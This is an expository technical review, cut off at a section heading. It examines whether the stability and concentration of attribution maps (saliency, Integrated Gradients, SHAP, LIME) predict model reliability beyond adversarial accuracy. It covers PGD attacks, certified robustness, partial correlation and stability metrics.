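# Do attribution-based explanations track model reliability beyond adversarial accuracy?

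## What is an attribution map, and what would count as tracking reliability?

An attribution map gives each feature of a machine-learning model's input a score that estimates how much the feature contributed to one particular output. A feature might be a pixel in an image, a word in a text, or a column in a table. Attribution maps for images are usually called saliency maps, and software draws them as heat maps over the picture. Attribution maps were originally meant to explain a model's outputs. If a network classifies a tissue sample as malignant, for example, a doctor will want to know which part of the image led to that result and can use the map to estimate this.

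Some researchers now also want to use the maps to measure the model itself. *TriGuard* (Mahato, Poudel and Dhungana, 2025) claims that two properties of the maps provide information about a model's safety that its accuracy under deliberate attack does not. These are stability, which is how little a map changes when the input changes slightly, and concentration, which is how much of the total attribution falls on a few features.

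*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) gives an example of why somemight believe that attribution maps carry information about reliability that accuracy under attack does not. Starting with a photograph that a classifier correctly labelled "trailer truck", the paper searches for a tiny change that would move the map but keep the label. No pixel value could shift by more than 8, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 255. The search succeeded, and the map now centred on a cloud above the truck. Accuracy under attack would not reflect this change, because the classifier's answer stayed correct.

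It does not even take an adversary. Across 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, random noise of the same size left less than 30% overlap, on average, between the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after. (The broad shape of the maps mostly survived the noise. The fine detail did not.)

*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) argues that instability matters because an explanation that is valid around some input ought to stay roughly constant for nearby inputs. This is a requirement on explanations, and failing it does not necessarily make the model unsafe, since the truck classifier was right both times. Most of the evidence on whether bad explanations indicate unsafe models comes from image and tabular classifiers, so it does not automatically apply to language models or other systems.

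### How the methods compute a map

If a model's score for a class is a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel, and no special method is needed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) extended this idea to deep networks. A deep network's class score f(x) is not a weighted sum overall, but close to a particular input x it can be approximated by one whose weights are the partial derivatives of f with respect to each pixel. The plain gradient map consists of the absolute values of these derivatives (for a colour image, the largest across the three colour channels at each pixel). Computing it takes a single backward pass through the network. The map measures sensitivity, which is how much the score would change if a pixel changed by a tiny amount.

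A feature can contribute to a model's output even where the output is not sensitive to small changes in that feature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the plain gradient gives the model's only feature no importance, although that feature accounts for the entire output.

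Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients on the way to the input instead of reading off only the last one. It needs a reference input x′, a "blank" against which to compare the real input (papers call it the baseline). For images the usual choice is a black picture. The method moves in a straight line from x′ to x, and the attribution of feature i is

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

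In the example with x′ = 0 and x = 2, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second half. The integral is therefore 1/2, and the attribution is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which equals f(2) − f(0).

The scores of all the features always sum to f(x) − f(x′), the difference in output between the real input and the reference. This property is called completeness, and it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the approximation within 5%. Completeness also gives users a way to check the approximation. If the scores do not add up to the difference in output, the sum needs more points.

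Gradients can also change sharply between images that look the same. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) tracked the derivatives for one pixel along a short path between two images that a person can't tell apart. The derivatives fluctuated widely, even though the network classified every image on the path correctly. Their method, also called SmoothGrad, makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each and averages the resulting maps. Judging by eye, they found that noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked well and that using more than 50 copies made little further difference.

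Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) builds its map from an image network's last convolutional layer rather than from the input pixels. Each channel in that layer responds to some pattern at each location. Grad-CAM weights every channel by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that channel, adds the weighted channels together and discards negative values. The resulting map is coarse, only 14 by 14 cells for two widely used networks of the time.

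SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines a calculation that starts from the model's average prediction, reveals the input's features one at a time, and credits each feature with the resulting change in the expected prediction. Each feature's score is the average of its credits over every possible order. The scores sum to the difference between the actual prediction and the average one, which is SHAP's counterpart of completeness.

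LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*) treats the model as a black box, so it needs no gradients. It makes many altered copies of an input by deleting words or greying out patches, then runs the model on each copy. It fits a small linear model to the results, with more weight on copies close to the original, and uses the linear model's coefficients as the attribution map.

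Completeness fixes the total credit but not how it is split among the inputs. In another example from Sundararajan and colleagues, a model outputs the smaller of two numbers. With reference (0, 0) and input (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one along the whole line from reference to input and so controls the output. Shapley averaging gives each number half, because the output rises only once both numbers have changed to their input values, and each number changes last in half of the orders. Both results are correct for their methods, and both satisfy completeness because the credits sum to 1.

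The scores also depend on the reference input. If the reference is black, every black pixel has x_i = x′_i and scores zero under Integrated Gradients, whatever the network does with it, so the map cannot highlight a black ball on a white background. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, lists common choices of reference, including all-zero inputs, the population mean, samples from the training data and blurred copies of the input. It concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions. It also warns against reading the scores as causal effects, meaning what would happen if someone intervened on the feature in the world. Most methods compute associations relative to a reference, and a causal reading needs further assumptions about how the data arose.

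This matters for the claim about safety because a change in an attribution map might come from the model or from one of the choices made in producing the map.

### Accuracy under attack

The comparison measure is adversarial accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attacker changes each one within a fixed bound. For images, the bound is usually a limit ε on the change to any single pixel value.

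The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the basis of both testing and training. The attacker has full access to the network and tries to raise its loss L, which training lowers. L grows as the model gives the true label a lower probability.

1. Pick a random starting point within ε of the original image x.
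2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel by a small fixed step η in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Pull back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then start again from a new random point. The model fails on this image if any of the runs ends in a wrong label.

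Steps 2 to 4 fit on one line, with Π for the projection and y for the true label:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y)\right)$$

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026), for example, used PGD to test classifiers of small greyscale images of clothing, with 20 steps of size ε/4 and three random starts, and kept the worst result for each image. PGD follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and the plain gradient map is the gradient of the class score with respect to the input. These gradients are closely related, which is one reason to suspect that the maps might add little to what an evaluator learns from an attack.

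Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues look for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the change δ within the bound that increases the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer minimum by choosing weights that make this worst-case loss as small as possible. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of training images and uses the altered images to update the weights. Under their strongest attacks, Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy with this method on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and more than 89% on handwritten digits.

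A low enough loss at the inner maximum would guarantee that no allowed change fools the network, but nobody can tell whether PGD has found that maximum. It may stop at a local peak in the loss when a higher one exists elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues looked for higher peaks by restarting the attack 100,000 times on each of a handful of images, and the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as strong evidence that PGD is about as good as any attack that relies on gradients, but conceded that isolated higher peaks could exist.

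Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, later retested more than 50 models from 35 papers proposing defences. For 13 of the models, accuracy under attack was more than 10% lower than the published figure. In one CIFAR-10 defence, the network was so confident that the computer rounded almost every entry of the loss gradient to zero, so PGD had no direction to follow. The attack began to work when Croce and Hein divided the network's raw scores by a constant. This rescaling changes none of the network's decisions, so the network had been just as vulnerable to attack before it.

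The retest used AutoAttack, which combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that set their own step size, one attack that looks for the nearest point where the decision changes, and one that uses no gradients. AutoAttack is still a popular benchmark, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). A successful attack proves that a model is vulnerable at that input, but AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples that exist, so the adversarial accuracy it measures is an upper bound on the model's accuracy against a perfect attacker.

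Certified robustness gives a lower bound on accuracy under attack. A certificate is a proof that no change within a given bound alters the prediction. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) obtain certificates by building a new classifier from an existing one. The new classifier gives the answer that the old one returns most often when random noise is added to the input. The larger the winning margin, the larger the radius within which the answer cannot change. On ImageNet, they certified 49% accuracy against changes of Euclidean size below 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. That bound is small, since changing one colour value of one pixel by half its range would reach it. Because certificates tend to cover only small changes, most studies report results from attacks instead.

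### Reliability in use

To tell whether maps track reliability, a researcher has to be able to measure reliability separately from the maps. Here, reliability means that the model is right when it is used. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguished trusting a single prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it, and the outcomes that matter here concern both kinds of trust.

For single predictions, the researcher records whether the model got each test case right and, when it was wrong, checks whether the error could have been predicted from the map for that case. This matters to a doctor reading one scan, because the model's average performance is of limited help in judging a single prediction.

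For whole models, one measure of reliability is accuracy under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The researcher compares models to see whether those with more stable or more concentrated maps lose less accuracy when the photographs come from a different camera or the patients from a different hospital.

The remaining outcome is reliance on shortcuts, features that predict the label in the training data but not in general. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it scored 94% on held-out posts. LIME explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.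 The problem could not be detected from held-out accuracy because the held-out posts came from the same source and had the same headers.

Adversarial accuracy can miss these failures too. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia from a hospital's mark in the corner of an X-ray. The mark is large and high in contrast, so no change within a small ε will erase it. The model might therefore remain highly accurate under PGD but fail badly at the next hospital. Another measure could add information about reliability in such cases. Finding out whether stability and concentration do so requires an experiment that a useless measure would fail.

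### When does a second measure add information?

An attribution measure tracks reliability beyond adversarial accuracy if an evaluator can predict reliability better with both than with adversarial accuracy alone. We call this improvement added information. A correlation between the attribution measure and reliability is not enough to show added information, because the measure might correlate with reliability only through adversarial accuracy, which the evaluator already has.

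For a comparison across models, let Y be the outcome, say accuracy on shifted data. Let S be the attribution measure, say stability, and let A be adversarial accuracy. Write r(YS) for the ordinary correlation between Y and S, and likewise for the other pairs. The partial correlation of S with Y, holding A fixed, is

$$r_{YS\cdot A} = \frac{r_{YS} - r_{YA}\,r_{SA}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{YA}^2)(1 - r_{SA}^2)}}$$

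The formula gives the correlation between what is left of Y and what is left of S after subtracting a straight-line prediction of each from A. If these residuals are uncorrelated, S adds nothing to A that a linear prediction of Y could use.

The partial correlation can be very different from the raw correlation. If r(YS) = 0.3, r(YA) = 0.5 and r(SA) = 0.6, models with more stable maps tend to do better on shifted data, and a paper could report the 0.3 as a success. But the numerator of the partial correlation is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0, so the partial correlation is zero. Adversarial accuracy accounts for the whole association between stability and the outcome, and adding S to a linear prediction of Y from A would not improve it.

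If r(YA) stays at 0.5 but S and A are uncorrelated, so that r(SA) = 0, and r(YS) = 0.4, the partial correlation is 0.4 / √0.75, or about 0.46. Adversarial accuracy alone accounts for 25% of the variation in the outcome, and the two measures together account for 41%. A result like this would support the use of attribution measures.

If r(SA) is again 0 but r(YS) is 0 as well, the partial correlation is zero and S is noise. A random number drawn for each model would show the same pattern. A lack of correlation with adversarial accuracy therefore does not by itself show that an attribution measure supplies a "complementary" signal, though papers sometimes offer it as evidence of one. A useful independent measure and a meaningless one both have r(SA) = 0, and telling them apart requires data on Y.

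The partial correlation can also be far from zero when S has no correlation with the outcome. With r(YS) = 0, r(YA) = 0.5 and r(SA) = 0.6, it is about −0.43. This happens because S shares with A some variation that is irrelevant to the outcome, and subtracting that variation makes A a better predictor. A zero correlation with reliability is therefore not enough to rule out a measure, and the evaluator needs all three correlations.

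The same logic applies to errors on single inputs, where the outcome is whether the model made an error. Adversarial accuracy describes a whole model, so this comparison needs a per-input substitute, such as whether PGD succeeded on that input or how large a change it required. The natural procedure is to fit one predictor of error using only the substitute and another that also uses the attribution measure, then compare the two on new inputs.

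One practical difficulty with the test is sample size. Studies that compare models often include only a dozen or two, and with 20 models, a partial correlation of 0.46 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.76, which barely excludes zero.

A weak attack can also make stability seem to add information beyond robustness when it doesn't. Suppose true robustness fits the first set of numbers above, so that stability adds nothing to it, but the attack is weak and the measured A correlates only 0.7 with true robustness, the rest being random error. Then r(YA) falls from 0.5 to 0.35 and r(SA) from 0.6 to 0.42, while r(YS) stays at 0.3. The partial correlation rises from zero to about 0.18, only because stability correlates with the robustness that the attack failed to measure. Showing convincingly that stability adds information therefore requires measuring A with a strong attack.

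## How are the stability and the concentration of a map measured?

To test whether stability adds information, an evaluator needs a numerical score for it. Most stability scores compare the attribution map e(x) of an input x with the map e(x′) of a slightly changed input x′. They differ in how they measure the distance between the two maps and in whether they report the largest change near x or an average. These choices can change which of two attribution methods ranks as more stable.

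### The largest change near an input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use the local Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of the change in the map to the change in the input:

$$L(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\| \le r} \frac{\|e(x)-e(x')\|_2}{\|x-x'\|_2}$$

The subscript 2 marks the L2, or Euclidean, distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences across features. A lower L means a more stable map. The maximum covers only a small neighbourhood of radius r because we have no reason to expect similar explanations for very different inputs.

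Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a deep network. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for it with Bayesian optimisation, a method for functions that are slow to evaluate, and allowed 200 evaluations per input (40 for LIME and SHAP, which take longer). For one photograph of a dog, the search found a nearly identical image that lowered the classifier's confidence only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but markedly changed the plain gradient map. For tables of categorical data, where a tiny change to a feature is meaningless, they compared each example only with real test examples close to it. They use L only to compare methods and do not regard any value of it as ideal.

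Max-sensitivity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, drops the division:

$$\mathrm{SENS}(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\| \le r} \|e(x')-e(x)\|$$

This can never exceed r times L(x), and it stays finite in a common case where L does not. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the border between two. Inputs on opposite sides of a border can be arbitrarily close while their gradient maps differ by the whole jump, so the jump divided by the distance between them has no upper limit.

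L and max-sensitivity are both worst-case measures, and both depend on the map's scale. If an attribution method doubled every value it assigns, both would double too.

Evaluators often estimate the two scores by random sampling. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, drew 50 random changes for each of 100 ImageNet photographs, moving each pixel value by at most 0.1. With this procedure, the two scores are the same measurement on different scales. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each moves by a uniformly random amount between −0.1 and 0.1, the Euclidean size of the whole change is almost always close to √(150,528 × 0.01/3), or 22.4. The Lipschitz estimate is then max-sensitivity divided by 22.4. The published figures for ResNet101, an image classifier, fit this. Integrated Gradients had a max-sensitivity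 of 0.6872 and a Lipschitz estimate of 0.0307, SmoothGrad had 0.1391 and 0.0062, and both ratios are 22.4. Agreement between the two scores in such a study is therefore not extra evidence.

Random sampling, like a weak attack, also tends to make maps look more stable than they are, because a few random directions are unlikely to include the worst one.

Yeh and colleagues point out that an attribution method can get the best possible max-sensitivity, zero, by returning the same map for every input. They also proved that averaging maps over nearby inputs, as SmoothGrad does, gives a max-sensitivity no higher than the average of the original values over those inputs. On handwritten digits, SmoothGrad cut the plain gradient's max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 without any change to the network.

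### Relative scores

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, remove the dependence on scale by using percentage changes. Their relative input stability is

$$\mathrm{RIS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\frac{e(x)-e(x')}{e(x)}\right\|_p}{\max\left(\left\|\frac{x-x'}{x}\right\|_p,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

The divisions inside the bars are done separately for each feature, p sets the kind of distance (p = 2 is Euclidean), and ε_min is a small number that prevents division by zero. Despite the name, a higher value means a less stable map.

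Two inputs can look alike and receive the same class while the network processes them differently. In a toy network, Agarwal and colleagues found changed inputs that kept their class although their internal representations resembled those of the other class. A faithful map ought to change in such a case. Their other two scores therefore compare the change in the map with the change in the model's behaviour. Write z(x) for the values in a hidden layer and h(x) for the logits, the raw class scores that the network computes before turning them into probabilities. Relative representation stability and relative output stability are

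$$\mathrm{RRS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\frac{e(x)-e(x')}{e(x)}\right\|_p}{\max\left(\left\|\frac{z(x)-z(x')}{z(x)}\right\|_p,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

$$\mathrm{ROS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\frac{e(x)-e(x')}{e(x)}\right\|_p}{\max\left(\|h(x)-h(x')\|_p,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

All three take the worst case over sampled neighbours, 50 per input in the experiments, and doubling every map leaves all three unchanged.

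One weakness of these formulas is that they divide feature by feature, so features with almost no attribution can dominate. A pixel that moves from 0.001 to 0.003 counts as a 200% change, while one that moves from 0.5 to 0.6 counts as only 20%. Another is that the output score, ROS, divides by a raw distance between logits rather than a percentage. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 10 would change neither its decisions nor the percentage changes in its gradient maps, but it would cut ROS to a tenth and make the network look ten times more stable, unless ε_min sets the denominator.

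Myana and colleagues use a version of the input score that divides the size of the whole change by the size of the whole map, which avoids the problem with near-zero pixels. This version reversed one of their comparisons. On ResNet101, SmoothGrad had a much better max-sensitivity than Integrated Gradients (0.14 against 0.69) but a much worse relative input stability (102 against 30), probably because SmoothGrad's maps had smaller scores overall, so a small absolute change was a large relative one.

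### Ranks, top pixels and visual patterns

Someone looking at a heat map sees which regions are brightest, and the software usually rescales the colours anyway. Many researchers therefore compare the order of the scores rather than their size. Take a map of four pixels with scores (4, 3, 2, 1), and compare it with a doubled copy and with a copy that swaps the first two scores:

| Measure | Doubled: (8, 6, 4, 2) | Swapped: (3, 4, 2, 1) |
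|---|---|---|
| L2 distance from the original | 5.48 | 1.41 |
| Spearman correlation | 1 | 0.8 |
| Kendall correlation | 1 | 0.67 |
| Top-1 Jaccard overlap | 1 | 0 |
| Top-2 Jaccard overlap | 1 | 1 |

The doubled map is farther from the original in L2 distance than the swapped map is, although it highlights the same pixels as the original in the same order. The swapped map has zero top-1 overlap with the original because their highest-ranked pixels differ.

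Spearman's rank correlation for n features without ties is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d_i is the number of places by which feature i moves in the ranking. In the swapped map two pixels move by one place each, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Kendall's correlation looks at pairs of features instead, and divides the number of pairs that keep their order minus the number that reverse it by the number of all pairs. Here that is (5 − 1)/6. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies both to tabular data, ranking features by the absolute size of their scores. With that choice, a feature that flips from strong evidence for a class to equally strong evidence against it keeps its rank, and neither correlation registers the flip.

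The top-k Jaccard overlap is the number of features in both top-k sets divided by the number in at least one of them:

$$J_k = \frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(e(x)) \cap \mathrm{top}_k(e(x'))|}{|\mathrm{top}_k(e(x)) \cup \mathrm{top}_k(e(x'))|}$$

*Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) sets k to 100, the top 0.07% of 150,528 values. Jaccard figures are lower than the plain overlap that Ghorbani and colleagues reported for their noise experiment. If two top-100 lists share 50 pixels, their plain overlap is 50%, but their Jaccard overlap is 50/150, or a third.

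Structural similarity (SSIM), which engineers developed to judge image quality, compares the maps A and B as pictures, one small window at a time:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_A\mu_B + c_1)(2\sigma_{AB} + c_2)}{(\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2+c_1)(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+c_2)}$$

Here μ is the mean score within the window, σ² is the variance, σ_AB is the covariance between the maps, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that keep the division stable. Identical maps have an SSIM of 1. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar use windows of 11 by 11 pixels and first stretch each map so that its scores run from 0 to 1. This stretching makes SSIM independent of scale. Without it, a map and a copy with every score doubled would have an SSIM of about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

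Each of these measures compares one pair of maps, so a researcher can report the average or the minimum over many pairs. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* averages over images, applying one fixed change at a time, such as a 15-degree rotation or JPEG compression. When an image is rotated or shifted, a pixel-by-pixel comparison can make a good map look unstable, because the map should move with the object and its top pixels will then be in new places.

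The suite's overall score is the mean of SSIM, Jaccard overlap and a Spearman correlation rescaled to (ρ + 1)/2. Two unrelated rankings get about 0.5 on the Spearman part because their ρ is near 0. They get almost 0 on the Jaccard part because two random sets of 100 pixels out of 150,528 rarely share any. A moderate overall score could therefore come from very different kinds of agreement, so the three parts are more informative separately.

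### Why both inputs should have the same predicted class

If a small change to the input changes the prediction from "cat" to "dog", the new map explains the dog score and should differ from a map for the cat score.

Including pairs in which the predicted class changes would also undermine the test of whether stability adds information beyond adversarial accuracy. A model that is easy to attack changes its predictions more often under small input changes, so its maps would look unstable even if they stayed the same whenever the class did. Stability would then correlate with adversarial accuracy by construction, because it would partly measure the same thing.

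Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe input changes too subtle to affect the prediction much, but their formula does not include this requirement. Agarwal and colleagues build a similar requirement into their formulas by taking the maximum only over neighbours with the same predicted class. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar check that the predicted class is unchanged before they compute any score, and report the share of pairs that pass. They present the lack of such a requirement as a general flaw of earlier measures, overlooking the definitions of Agarwal and colleagues. The check can matter a great deal, since the prediction changed in up to 99% of pairs in some of their experimental conditions.

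Filtering makes models harder to compare. A fragile model's stability score comes only from the inputs on which its prediction did not change, and these may be the easy ones. Two models can then be scored on different sets of images. Using only the pairs on which both models keep their predictions would be fairer, though it leaves fewer pairs.

Requiring the top class to stay the same is also a weak condition. A model's confidence could fall from 99% to 51% without changing the top class, and a map that shifted in response might be correctly reflecting that drop. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar mention a stricter filter that would limit the change in confidence, but leave its effect as an open question.

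### Concentration

Concentration needs only one map. The usual first step is to take the absolute value of every score, because positive and negative scores would otherwise cancel, and divide by the total. This gives each feature a share p_i, and the shares sum to 1. The entropy of the map is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \ln p_i$$

in units called nats. It is 0 when one feature has all the attribution and ln n when all n features have equal shares, so low entropy means high concentration.

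The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, runs the other way:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} |p_i - p_j|}{2n}$$

The Gini index is 0 when every feature has an equal share of the attribution and approaches 1 as the attribution concentrates on a single feature. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) applies it to the absolute values of Integrated Gradients and SHAP scores. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) makes the Gini index of a model's average attributions part of the training objective. Because a developer can train a model to have concentrated attributions, there is reason for caution about treating concentration as a sign of any other property.

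Suppose a map of four pixels has the shares (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01). Its entropy is −0.97 ln 0.97 − 3 × 0.01 ln 0.01, which is 0.030 + 0.138, or about 0.17 nats. For the Gini index, the large share differs from each of the three small ones by 0.96, and the double sum counts each difference twice, so the total is 6 × 0.96 = 5.76. Dividing by 2 × 4 gives 0.72. The maximum for n pixels is 1 − 1/n, which is 0.75 here. For four equal shares of 0.25, the entropy is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, and the Gini index is 0.

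Raw entropies are not comparable across datasets because the maximum entropy of a map grows with the number of input features. A 28 × 28 greyscale image from the standard handwritten digits has 784 features and a maximum entropy of ln 784 ≈ 6.66. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 features and a maximum of ln 3072 ≈ 8.03. If a CIFAR-10 map spreads its attribution evenly over half of the features and gives the rest nothing, its entropy is ln 1536 ≈ 7.34. A digit map with no concentration at all has an entropy of only 6.66, so it would seem more concentrated than the CIFAR-10 map. Raw entropies are not always comparable within a dataset either, since one researcher may merge the three colour channels and another may not. Merging them lowers the CIFAR-10 maximum from 8.03 to ln 1024 ≈ 6.93.

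Dividing the entropy by ln n, where n is the number of features, puts every map on a scale from 0 to 1 and removes most of the dependence on n. A map spread evenly over half its features then scores 0.90 for the digits and 0.91 for CIFAR-10. The Gini index gives 0.5 in both cases.

Entropy and the Gini index depend only on the attribution values, not on where those values are in the map. Shuffling a map's pixels changes neither measure, so ten bright pixels on a tumour score the same as ten equally bright pixels scattered over the background.

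Concentration and stability can also be linked by arithmetic alone. If the scores are positive and sum to 1, the concentrated four-pixel map above has an L2 norm of 0.97, and the even map has a norm of 0.5. A map that spreads the same total evenly over 150,528 features has a norm of 0.0026. The distance between two maps cannot exceed the sum of their norms, so a method that spreads its scores thinly gets a low max-sensitivity almost automatically.

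Myana and colleagues' method probably benefits from this. It changes Integrated Gradients by weighting features more evenly along the path, with a setting that controls how evenly. On ResNet101, its max-sensitivity was about 8,000 times lower than that of Integrated Gradients. Its relative input stability, which corrects for the size of the map, was also lower, but only about 28 times.

### Guarantees in place of samples

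An evaluator who samples changes to the input may miss the worst one. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) addressed this in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* by adapting randomized smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues used to certify predictions. They certify the top-K overlap, the number of the K highest-scoring features that remain in the top K after the worst change of Euclidean size at most ρ.

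The method scales each map to run from 0 to 1 and averages it over many copies of the input with random noise of standard deviation σ. The averaging limits how far a small change can move any score. If a feature has the smoothed score s, it will stay at least as high as every feature whose score is now at or below

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(s) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ρ a quarter of σ, for example, a pixel at 0.80 cannot fall below any pixel now at 0.63 or less.

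The overlap must be at least i if this bound keeps the i-th highest pixel above the one at rank 2K − i. If fewer than i of the old top K remained, at least one of the old top i would have dropped out, and at least K − i + 1 pixels would have come in from below rank K. The lowest of these would have started below rank 2K − i and overtaken a pixel from the old top i, which the bound rules out.

In practice, the average is taken over a finite number of noisy copies, and the sampling error weakens the guarantee. For an ImageNet photograph and 95% confidence, 50 copies (a common choice for SmoothGrad) would require a gap of at least 0.79 between two pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies and still found the bounds too weak. They obtained useful bounds only after setting the top pixels of each noisy map to 1 and all others to 0 before averaging. The guarantee therefore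 applies to this modified map and not to the plain gradient map of the same network.

In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) later certified the importance of individual pixels in a similar way. Their procedure treats the attribution method as a black box, and they tested it with 12 methods on five ImageNet models.

### Soft stability

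Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, a paper from the NeurIPS conference, use the word "stability" for a different property. They take the highest-scoring features of an input, the top quarter in their experiments, and hide everything else. Then they reveal up to r of the hidden features at random and check whether the prediction stays the same. The stability rate is the probability that it does:

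$$\tau_r = \Pr_{\alpha'}\left[f(x \odot \alpha') \cong f(x \odot \alpha)\right]$$

Here α is a list of ones and zeros that marks the visible features, x ⊙ α is the input with the other features set to zero, α′ is α with at most r more ones added at random, and ≅ means "gives the same predicted class". In one example, a classifier identified a loggerhead sea turtle from the patches that LIME had selected, but predicted "coral reef" when three more patches were visible.

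*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) used an earlier, stricter definition of stability, under which adding up to r features never changes the prediction. To guarantee this, Xue and colleagues had to replace the model with a smoothed one, which averages its predictions over random maskings of the input. Strong smoothing reduces accuracy, and the guarantees covered only small r. Jin and colleagues instead estimate the probability that the prediction stays the same, which they can do for any model by sampling. To get within ε of the true probability with confidence 1 − δ, they need ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) samples, however many features the input has. For ε = δ = 0.05, that is 738 samples.

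The estimate does not rule out rare failures. Each image has 196 patches and 49 are visible at the start, so there are more than half a million ways to reveal up to three others. All 738 samples could pass even if a few of those combinations changed the answer.

Soft stability measures a different property from stability under changes to the input, because the input and the map stay fixed. A linear model shows how much the two can differ. Suppose an input has four features, all equal to 1, with weights 2, −1.5, −1 and 1, and the model predicts "yes" when the weighted sum is positive. The sum is 0.5, so the prediction is "yes". The gradient map is the same for every input, so its local Lipschitz constant is zero and its rank correlation is always 1. Keeping only the top feature gives a sum of 2, which is again a "yes". There are seven ways to reveal up to two of the other features, including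 revealing none. Only revealing the second and third changes the prediction, because it lowers the sum to −0.5. The stability rate τ₂ is therefore 6/7, even though the map does not change at all when the input changes. Jin and colleagues relate their test to faithfulness, which is whether the features that a map marks are the ones the output depends on.

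## Does a map show what the model relies on?

An edge detector is an image filter that marks where brightness changes sharply, without using a classifier or training data. If someone presented its output as an attribution map, the map would be concentrated, because flat areas such as sky score close to zero, and a small change to the image would alter it only slightly. The map would also be identical for a good classifier, a bad one and one with random weights, so no one could use it to tell them apart.

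Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared an edge detector's output with the maps that common attribution methods produced for an ImageNet classifier, and some of the maps looked strikingly similar to it. People often judge maps by eye, and the outline of a bird looks like a good explanation of the label "bird" whether or not the classifier used the outline.

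### Randomising the weights and the labels

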